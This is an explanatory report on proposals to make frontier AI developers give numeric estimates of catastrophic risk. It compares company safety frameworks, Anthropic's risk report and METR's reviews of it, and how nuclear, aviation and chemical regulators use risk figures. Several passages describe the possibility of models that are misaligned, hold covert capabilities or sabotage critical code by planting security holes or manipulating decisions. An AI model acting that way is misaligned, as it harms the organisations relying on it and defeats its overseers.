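# Proposals to require numeric estimates of catastrophic risk from frontier AI developers

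## Risk estimates and what frontier developers provide today

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. People could use these models for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and some researchers fear that future systems will escape human control and cause large-scale harm. Between 2023 and 2026, some academics and think tanks proposed that these companies give numeric estimates of how likely their systems are to cause catastrophic harm and how severe it would be. Catastrophic harm roughly means mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, though the cut-off varies between proposals.

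The proposals also differ in what they would require. Some recommend that companies estimate their risks to guide their own decisions. Others would make permission to build or release a model depend on the estimate. Some mention a probability only as an illustration. Very few would legally require companies to send a regulator a number, and anyone drafting such a requirement would have to settle much that the proposals leave open, starting with what the number should describe.

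### What a complete estimate contains

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Severity can be a count of deaths or injuries, a sum of money, or an event, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Analysts can estimate likelihood from historical records, models or expert judgement. They may express either measure as a number, a range ("1–5%") or a word ("likely"), although purely verbal limits on risk seem to be very uncommon in regulation.

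A probability alone is easy to misread. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. The figure illustrates the idea but is too ambiguous for a regulatory filing. Suppose the risk without the system is 0.1% a year. If "0.01%" means percentage points, the risk rises to 0.11%. If it means 0.01% of the existing risk, the risk rises to 0.10001%, an increase a thousand times smaller. The period matters too, because an extra 0.01 percentage points a year adds up to about 0.1 percentage points over a decade.

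The estimate also has to name the system, since a model behind safeguards on a company's own servers poses a different risk from the same model as a free download. And it needs a baseline. The risk that a model adds to a stated baseline is its marginal risk, and this can be close to zero for every company in turn if each one counts its rivals' similar models as already there, even when all of them together have raised the danger a lot. A usable version of the example might run: in the twelve months after release, the public version of the model, with its safeguards working, raises the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon from 0.10% to 0.11%, compared with the same year without that model but with all others still on sale. (The figures are invented.)

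### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which a developer must take extra safety measures. Three kinds of threshold are in use or under discussion for AI, and they measure different things.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has stricter duties. Companies can easily measure computation and forecast it early in development, but it is a crude proxy for danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination.

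A capability threshold is a level of ability, shown in tests, at which extra safeguards become necessary. One of OpenAI's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It would be reached if a generational improvement in models, comparable to the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace continued for several months. Ability is a more direct indicator of danger than computation, and is still fairly practical to test.

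A risk threshold is the highest estimated risk that a company or regulator accepts. For example, a company might decide that the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal measure in theory, but they think current estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

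A benchmark score is one input to a risk estimate, and often the easiest one to obtain. If a model solves 80% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, an analyst estimating the likelihood of a billion-dollar attack still has to judge how many criminals would try, whether they could get around the model's safeguards, whether lack of skill was what had been holding them back, how well the likely targets defend themselves and what a successful intrusion would cost. If the analyst concludes that the model raises an attempt's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the same benchmark score could mean one extra success per decade with ten attempts a year, or ten extra successes every year with a thousand. The risk can also change even if the model doesn't, because attackers learn or defenders patch their systems.

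### What the companies' frameworks contain

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could base those thresholds on model capabilities, risk estimates, the safeguards in place or the circumstances of deployment, so a company could meet the commitment without estimating any probabilities. Most signatories that later published a safety framework, a policy explaining how a developer will manage severe risks, built it around capability thresholds.

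*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, is the fullest examination of these frameworks. It graded the policies of twelve companies. The list of signatories had grown since the summit, and six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed.

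The graders used 65 weighted criteria under four headings of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They took the criteria from SaferAI's risk management framework, which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each company on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% meant its policy did not mention the matter and 100% meant it met the highest possible standard. Vague promises ("we may consider") scored lower than firm ones. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two more reviewed them for consistency.

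Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision found anywhere in the twelve policies would have reached 54%. On analysing and evaluating risk, the heading that matters most for numerical estimates, even this composite company would have reached only 39%, the lowest such ceiling of the four. The results on the criteria closest to a quantitative risk threshold (a "risk tolerance", in SaferAI's vocabulary) were these:

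| What the criterion asks for | Scores of the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| A risk tolerance described at least in words, for example as a scenario | Eight at 25% or more; Meta highest, at 75% |
| A risk tolerance that combines severity with probability | None above 10% |
| A documented process for setting the tolerance, such as seeking outside guidance | Almost all 0% |
| Numerical thresholds for key risk indicators (measurable signs of danger, such as a benchmark score) | Eight at 10% or less |
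| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful evasion | None above 10% |
| Reasons to believe that the thresholds, taken together, keep the remaining risk below the tolerance | Six at 10% or less; Google DeepMind highest, at 50% |

The figures companies did give were for severity. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or when economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues found no statement from either company of the probability at which such an outcome would become unacceptable. Meta scored 10% on that criterion for expressing a hope that research would improve the quantification of risks and benefits. NVIDIA has a scoring formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability,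 but the graders found no link between it and any scenario of how harm would occur.

The percentages call for caution. SaferAI measured the companies against its own standard, which its researchers call aspirational, and it had helped G42, the company in third place, write its policy. The graders assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They graded only the frameworks, so a company with careful unpublished estimates would score no better than one with none. Reasonable people could also disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. The finding about probabilities is much less open to such doubt, because anyone can check whether a framework contains one.

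Some of the documents have since changed. SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic issued a third version in February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic because the third version abandons the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

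### Anthropic's verbal ratings and METR's reviews

Companies use frameworks to make promises about future decisions, but they give their judgement of existing models in other documents. The most relevant of these is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic …*, its 186 pages cover three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic formalised the first of these the most.

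Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In an earlier report on sabotage, Anthropic wrote that if a powerful organisation relies on AI models, for instance to write large amounts of critical code, the models might use that position to plant security holes or manipulate decisions. This could make a later catastrophe more likely. The company rated the overall risk as "very low but not negligible".

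Anthropic's August report builds its assessment from eight claims, most of them graded in words. It judges that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is "low". It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and supports this with four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that it would prevent catastrophic harm. A critic can attack any step of this argument but cannot recompute the result from the words alone, because whether four such judgements add up to "very unlikely" depends on how strong each one is and how far they rest on the same evidence.

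Anthropic's overall rating for this threat rose from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The labels show that the risk rose, but not whether it doubled or grew tenfold. They are also easy to confuse. In June, Anthropic (2026) had to correct the system card, or technical description, of its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the alignment risk was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body.

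METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment assessment in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

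So the company and its reviewers agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about why. This matters because a low rating based on the models' limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. The disagreement would have been clear with separate figures for what a model could do, how likely it is to try and how often safeguards would stop it.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It also found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A model can cross this threshold and still be rated low risk, because the threshold concerns its capabilities rather than the harm that would follow.

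### A personal figure for extinction

In September 2026, shortly after a colleague resigned with a public warning about superintelligence, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote on social media that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He presented the figure as his personal view, and it was not a company estimate. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Hubinger considered current risks low. According to a Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, he was concerned about superintelligence that arises when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves.

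His estimate and the company's rating do not contradict each other, because Anthropic assessed particular models that existed by mid-July, while Hubinger was talking about future systems from any developer over ten years. His statement is closer in form to a risk estimate than "low" is, because it specifies a harm, a period and a probability. But it lacks a named system and a baseline, and it is a lower bound, which Maxwell's headline presented as a flat 10%. The larger difference is that reviewers could examine Anthropic's rating claim by claim, as METR did, but cannot do that with a one-line opinion.

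Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a percentage from someone with Hubinger's title sounds like an expert finding, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. The objection would also apply to a company that reported the same figure in an official filing. It has less force against estimates of smaller, nearer-term harms, because developers can measure at least some of the components, such as how often a safeguard fails under attack.

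## How nuclear, aviation and process-plant regulators use risk figures

Frontier developers' frameworks contain almost no probabilities, but regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works have used them for decades. The AI proposals borrow heavily from these industries and sometimes copy their numbers. The role of those numbers in their original industries is easy to misjudge. The US nuclear regulator, for example, has had numerical safety goals since 1986 but has refused to make meeting them a condition of a licence.

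These regulators combine two kinds of analysis. A deterministic requirement is a test that a design must pass in a specified bad case, such as the rupture of a large coolant pipe, however unlikely that case is. The analyst makes pessimistic assumptions. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list as many accident sequences as they can, make realistic assumptions and estimate how often each sequence would occur. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed five industries and found both kinds of analysis in each, though in very different proportions.

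### Nuclear power in the United States

Early American reactor regulation was deterministic. Engineers could not yet calculate the odds of an accident, so they assumed a few severe ones and designed plants to withstand them. Nobody stated how much risk remained. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the British engineer F.R. Farmer suggested in 1967 that regulators judge accidents by their frequency and size together. But no method existed for doing this with the main American reactor type until the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400.

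The study combined event trees and fault trees. An event tree is a diagram that starts with something going wrong, such as a pipe break, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. A fault tree traces the failure of one safety system back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Analysts use fault trees to calculate the probabilities at the event tree's branches.

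Here is a small example with invented figures. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Either of two pumps can then cool the core, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But they share a power supply that fails 9 times in 10,000, which also stops the cooling. The fault tree adds these two routes:

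1/10,000 + 9/10,000 = 1/1,000

The event tree multiplies this by the frequency of the pipe break, so the sequence damages the core once in a million reactor-years. If the containment building then fails one time in ten, radioactive material escapes once in ten million reactor-years. An analyst who overlooked the shared power supply would have made both results ten times too low.

A full nuclear PRA can contain thousands of sequences, and analysts divide the work into three levels. At Level 1 they estimate how often the core suffers damage. At Level 2 they estimate the probability that the containment fails and radioactive material escapes, which requires further assumptions about the physics of a melting core. At Level 3 they estimate the effects on public health and the environment, which requires still more assumptions about weather, population and evacuation.

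The NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review WASH-1400. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had understated its uncertainties. In a January 1979 statement, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also stopped treating the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. The Commission's secretary told staff in a memo, *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979), to send out the study only with the Lewis report and the Commission's statement.

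Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Equipment failures and human errors had interacted in a way that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, WASH-1400 regained its credibility because it had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident. So the study proved useful for finding weak points even though the Commission had disowned its main risk figure.

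### The American safety goals

After Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards drafted numerical goals. Its 1980 proposal set an upper limit, above which a risk was unacceptable, and a lower level to aim for. It also gave slightly more weight to deaths in one large accident than to the same number of deaths spread over many small ones. The Commission tested a different version for two years and adopted its final policy in 1986.

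The final policy has two numerical objectives for the risk a plant adds. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Later industry guidance for advanced reactors converts these to 1 in 2,000,000 and 1 in 500,000 a year, which implies baseline risks of 1 in 2,000 for accidents and 1 in 500 for cancer. The Commission added that a risk above the 0.1% level would not necessarily be significant, so the objectives are softer than the committee's upper limits.

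The objectives cover only deaths. NRC staff considered contaminated land and economic damage several times, including after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but the Commission never adopted a goal for either. The nuclear goals are therefore little help in drafting an AI duty that counts billions of dollars in damage as catastrophic.

Calculating health effects for every routine decision is impractical, so the NRC uses two substitutes: a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large early release frequency below 1 in 100,000. A large early release is a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. According to Koessler and colleagues, the usual practice is to compare each risk estimate directly with a limit, but US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate. Their advice that AI companies derive capability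 thresholds from risk thresholds follows the same logic.

The NRC took years to find a good substitute for its health objectives. In 1986 the Commission proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define the term. Staff tried to write a definition until 1993, when they concluded that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. The Commission then let them stop.

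### What the figure does in American licensing

The plant's operator usually does the calculation and the NRC reviews it. In 1988 the NRC asked every operator to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It did not require a PRA, but most operators did one, and the quality varied.

In 1990 the Commission noted that the plants it had sampled were doing better than the health objectives, but it ruled that the results were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. Staff were to use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, not whether an individual plant offered adequate protection. The Commission also praised the industry's voluntary target for new designs, a core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000, but declined to make it mandatory.

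A plant above the 1 in 10,000 benchmark does not automatically lose its licence. But if its operator uses a PRA to justify a change to the plant or its procedures, the NRC expects the change not to increase the risk. To impose an upgrade on an existing plant beyond what adequate protection requires, the NRC must show that the upgrade would improve safety substantially and by enough to justify its cost. It treats a cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as clearly substantial.

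Newer American rules give PRA a larger role. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53, an optional licensing route that the NRC has added alongside its older ones. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* requires each plant on this route to have a PRA, another systematic risk evaluation or a combination of the two. The operator must update it at least every five years. Operators must still analyse design-basis accidents, the specified bad cases, deterministically and conservatively, and a person at the site boundary must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation. For other events, the eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires risk metrics that meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC, but gives no number. This leaves room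 for different reactor designs, but it moves the argument about how much risk to accept into each application.

Another proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators use quantitative results to show that a change to a plant brings no "more than minimal increase" in risk, which is one of the conditions for making a change without prior approval. A favorable result would give operators more freedom, so they would have an incentive to do the analysis but also to get a low number.

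### British limits and the ALARP principle

In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site estimates the site's risks and submits a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is safe enough, to the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Koessler and colleagues report that the Office regards a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

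Under ALARP, an operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the safety it brings. The test goes back to a 1949 English court case about a death in a coal mine. Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it deliberately favours safety.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year, and a new safeguard would halve that risk. Over forty years it would prevent 0.2 deaths on average. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. If the safeguard cost £500,000, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but ALARP would require it because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit. The operator could probably refuse if it cost £40 million. The American advisory committee's 1980 proposal would similarly have required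 further improvements, up to a fixed limit of $1 million for each delayed cancer death avoided and $5 million for each early death avoided.

Simple limits give a company no reason to reduce risk further once it has met them, a problem that ALARP solves. But ALARP depends on a regulator with enough expertise to challenge the company's view of what is practicable. It also requires an estimate of how much a safeguard reduces the risk, which is still hard to make for most AI safeguards.

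### Aircraft certification

An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy an aviation authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), before airlines can put a new model into service. Under FAA guidance from 1988, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours applies to each type of failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. Regulators derived it from accident records. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which left one per billion hours for each.

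To show compliance, the manufacturer lists the aircraft's functions, works out what would happen if each one failed, and grades the consequences from minor to catastrophic. Failures with worse consequences must be rarer. Engineers then build fault trees from the failure rates of components. They also look for single events that could cause several failures, such as a fragment of a broken engine cutting two hydraulic lines. The authority reviews the results but delegates part of this work to the manufacturer's staff.

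Test flights cannot confirm the final figure, because a thousand aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Manufacturers can calculate such a small number only by combining larger ones that they can measure. If two parts fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

Because so much depends on that independence, the FAA also has deterministic rules. No single failure may have catastrophic consequences, however improbable. For example, Touzet and colleagues note that a manufacturer must demonstrate that the aircraft can still climb safely after an engine fails at the worst possible moment during take-off. Engineers have no accepted way of showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, so for software manufacturers instead follow a prescribed development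 process, which is stricter when a failure would be more dangerous. The aviation limit is therefore a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears.

The calculation also depends on how the manufacturer grades each failure. Boeing graded unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it. That grade allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

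Since 2013, international standards have required airlines to have safety management systems for identifying and managing hazards. The guidance suggests placing each hazard in a table of likelihood and severity, so airlines do not need an estimate as precise as one in a billion.

### Chemical plants

Safety analysis of chemical plants and refineries usually begins with a qualitative study, such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team of engineers and operators goes through the plant's drawings section by section. They combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For "more pressure" in a vessel, they record what could cause it, what would happen next, which safeguards exist and whether these are enough.

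The team needs numbers when it decides how reliable a safeguard must be. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for electronic safety systems such as automatic shutdowns. For a system that acts only occasionally, the permitted failure rates are:

| Level | Failures per demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
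| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years and the relief valve fails one time in 100. Without other protection, the vessel would burst once in 1,000 years. If the company will accept one burst in 200,000 years, it needs to add an automatic shutdown that fails at most once in 200 demands, which corresponds to SIL 2. As in aviation, the failure rates cover random hardware faults. The standard prescribes development and testing methods to address software errors and other design mistakes. The company or an independent assessor normally checks the result, and a regulator may see it only during an inspection.

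Regulators can judge the danger from a whole plant with a frequency-fatality (F-N) curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. A plant is within the limit if its curve stays below the regulator's line. For many years the Dutch guide line was F = 0.001/N². It allowed accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years, and at least 1,000 deaths once in a billion years. Accidents ten times as deadly had to be a hundred times rarer, which reflects a strong aversion to large disasters.

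An F-N curve could also accommodate the developers' different definitions of severe harm. xAI's cut-off of one hundred deaths and OpenAI's of thousands would be points on the same curve, and a regulator could set a frequency limit at each.

The Netherlands and the United States ask chemical plants for quite different things:

| | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the analysis | The operator, with software and failure frequencies that the government prescribes | The operator, with release conditions that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes |
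| What the operator calculates | The yearly probability that an accident would kill someone who was always at a given spot outside the plant | How far a worst-case release would reach, and how many people live within that distance |
| Who receives the result | The authorities responsible for permits and land use | The EPA, at least every five years |
| Limit | 1 in 1,000,000 a year at homes, schools and hospitals | None |
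| What follows | The authorities can refuse a permit or keep such buildings out of the area | If the worst case would reach no members of the public, the plant can qualify for lighter duties |

For a toxic gas, the operator of an American process plant normally assumes that the largest vessel releases its entire contents within ten minutes. Most operators must also describe a more likely accident, but they don't have to estimate how likely it is. Separate workplace rules require a hazard analysis, and a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is one accepted method.

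Worst-case distances are easier to check because they don't depend on an estimate of how often a tank fails. But they are the same for a well-run plant and a careless one with the same tank. The Dutch probability could in principle differ between the two, but the prescribed failure frequencies give similar equipment similar results however well the operator maintains it. There is still a good reason to prescribe frequencies. When seven teams analysed the same ammonia plant for a European project called ASSURANCE around 2000, they gave very different frequencies for the same accidents. Since 2024 the Netherlands has moved some way towards the American approach. It has kept its limit on individual risk, but for accidents that could kill many people, planners now work mainly with zones based on how far the effects would reach.

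### Banks and submarines

Banks rely mostly on probabilities. One standard measure is value at risk. If a portfolio has a one-day 95% value at risk of $1 million, there is a 95% chance that it will lose no more than that in a day. The measure doesn't show whether the loss on the worst 5% of days could be $2 million or $200 million. A related measure, conditional value at risk, averages the losses on those days. Regulators add deterministic stress tests, in which a bank has to show that it could survive a specified recession or market crash, whatever its probability.

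The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, by contrast, does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence, because nobody can verify them. The Navy created the programme after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Its only purpose is to make sure that the hull stays watertight and that a submarine can recover from flooding. According to Touzet and colleagues, the Navy certifies a submarine on "objective quality evidence", meaning statements based on observations, measurements or tests that someone can verify. A record of the material in a valve or a pressure test of a pipe would qualify. If the evidence is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, even if a skilled person did it well.

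Navy submarine engineers still use fault trees and event trees to work out how a disaster could happen. They must then show that the submarine can withstand it, without estimating how likely it is. The Navy makes limited use of probabilities where it has no past evidence. Touzet and colleagues mention a study of fires in new lithium-ion batteries that used likelihood estimates to improve the design, but not to replace the evidence for certification.

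The US Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, but the fleet is small, and the Navy both owns it and controls how its crews train and operate. The programme works because engineers know what a hull must withstand and can test whether it does. SaferAI wants similar guarantees for the most severe AI risks, although its researchers accept that such guarantees are not possible for today's models.

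### What made the figures usable

The most important condition was data on components. Pumps, valves and sensors fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and pumps of the same type behave much alike in different plants. Analysts could therefore estimate the frequency of accidents that had never happened. AI developers can also measure how often a safeguard fails, but attackers adapt, so a failure rate from last month's tests may already be out of date.

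Engineers also had designs with clear boundaries. A reactor has a known set of parts that obey known physical laws, and it does one job in one place. Analysts still missed things, as Three Mile Island showed, but they had design drawings to re-examine. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of parts, and people can use it for almost anything. Later sections describe researchers' attempts to adapt PRA to such models.

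Accident records let regulators set limits and check estimates against experience. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure came directly from such a record. The world's nuclear power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have had a core meltdown (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the American benchmark rate of one per 10,000. The comparison is crude, since the reactors had different designs and regulators and a single tsunami caused three of the meltdowns, but nobody can make even a crude comparison for AI catastrophes.

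Cybersecurity is closer to AI in this respect, and its use of risk figures is less settled. Touzet and colleagues note that many organisations do not publish data on breaches, that attackers adapt to new defences and that one attack can spread through many connected systems. The most widely used scoring system rates how severe a software vulnerability is but largely leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit it. Insurers want estimates in dollars, which a method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk produces by simulation. But analysts who use it often assume that risks are independent and that extreme losses are rare, which can make the largest losses look smaller or less likely than they are.

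## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

Before anyone can judge a risk estimate, somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. Without an accident record like aviation's, the limit for AI has to come from an argument about how much harm society will accept, and in exchange for what. Much of that argument goes back to the June 2024 paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. When the OECD asked the public in 2024 for useful publications on AI thresholds, respondents named this paper most often, according to Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. (Schuett co-wrote both.)

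### Direct and indirect use

A company can use a risk threshold directly by estimating a model's risk before training or releasing it and comparing the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again, or does not train or release the model.

Under the indirect approach, the company does most of the risk analysis in advance and converts the risk limit into a capability threshold that its testers can check. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with biological weapons. The example below adapts theirs, using invented figures.

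The company first sets a limit, for example that a model may not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people by more than 0.01 percentage points. Analysts then build a risk model, which sets out the stages leading to the harm and the probability of each. Suppose one group without expert training makes a serious attempt every two years. It has to obtain a pathogen (10% chance), grow enough of it (5%) and release it effectively (20%). Each attempt then has a 0.1% chance of success, so the yearly risk of a successful attack is 0.05%.

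The limit allows the yearly risk to rise to 0.06%. If the model helps only with growing the pathogen, the chance of success at that stage can rise from 5% to 6%, which is the capability threshold for a model without safeguards. Suppose safeguards block nine in ten of the groups that seek the model's help. The company can then accept a much more capable model that gives the remaining groups a 15% chance, because the average over all groups is still 6%.

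Finally, the company needs a test that shows when a model has reached the threshold. It could run a trial in which novices try to grow a harmless microbe, some with the model's help and some without. By the usual statistical standards, such a trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to distinguish a 6% success rate from a 5% one, but only about 140 to distinguish 15% from 5%. A strict limit can easily produce a capability threshold that nobody can afford to test. The company would then have to rely on expert judgement again.

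The indirect approach still requires a risk estimate. Its advantage is that the company makes the estimate early, giving outsiders time to examine it, and can use it for several models. But the threshold goes out of date when conditions change. If attempts became twice as frequent, the limit would allow the chance of growing the pathogen to rise only to 5.5%, even though the model was the same.

### The case for and against risk thresholds

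The main argument Koessler and colleagues give for risk thresholds is that these are more principled than capability thresholds. People worry about AI-assisted attacks because of the deaths and damage they could cause, and a test score matters only insofar as it predicts that harm. A company that sets a capability threshold also accepts some level of risk, but people outside the company don't know what that level is, and people inside may not know either.

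A common measure of risk would also help a company spend its safety budget sensibly. A company might tolerate a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths from cyberattacks while spending heavily to push the chance of the same harm from biological weapons below 1 in a million. Moving some of the money to cybersecurity would probably save lives, but the company might never notice this if it used unrelated capability thresholds for the two risks.

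Setting a limit in advance also makes motivated reasoning harder. Once a company has paid for an expensive training run, its staff have a strong incentive to conclude that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. But this argument supports any threshold fixed in advance, including a capability threshold.

A limit on risk lets a company choose its own safeguards and replace them with better or cheaper ones without a change to the rule. The limit can also reflect factors that tests of the model won't measure, such as the number of attackers or the state of hospital defences.

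Risk estimates are poor, which weakens the case for basing limits on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, prefers capability thresholds mainly for this reason. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites the lack of historical data, the possibility that AI systems may fail in unprecedented ways, and the difficulty of modelling how AI and society interact. The Forum considers capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between compute and risk thresholds. It accepts that capability tests can miss how people will use a system, and that risk thresholds would be a more direct basis for decisions if there were reliable ways to estimate risk.

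Koessler and colleagues at GovAI take a similar view, but they want companies to write down a risk limit now and use it when they set capability thresholds, however rough the estimate. Anyone who picks a capability threshold has to make some judgement about risk anyway, and an explicit judgement is easier to criticise.

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes two thresholds that companies apply in sequence. The first is a capability that could enable extreme harm if the company added no safeguards. When a model reaches it, the company applies the second, which is whether the model, with safeguards, is safe enough to deploy or train further. The company considers the model's abilities, the likely effectiveness of the safeguards and society's resilience. A risk estimate would be based on the same factors, so companies already judge whether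 the remaining risk is acceptable, though they don't put a number on it.

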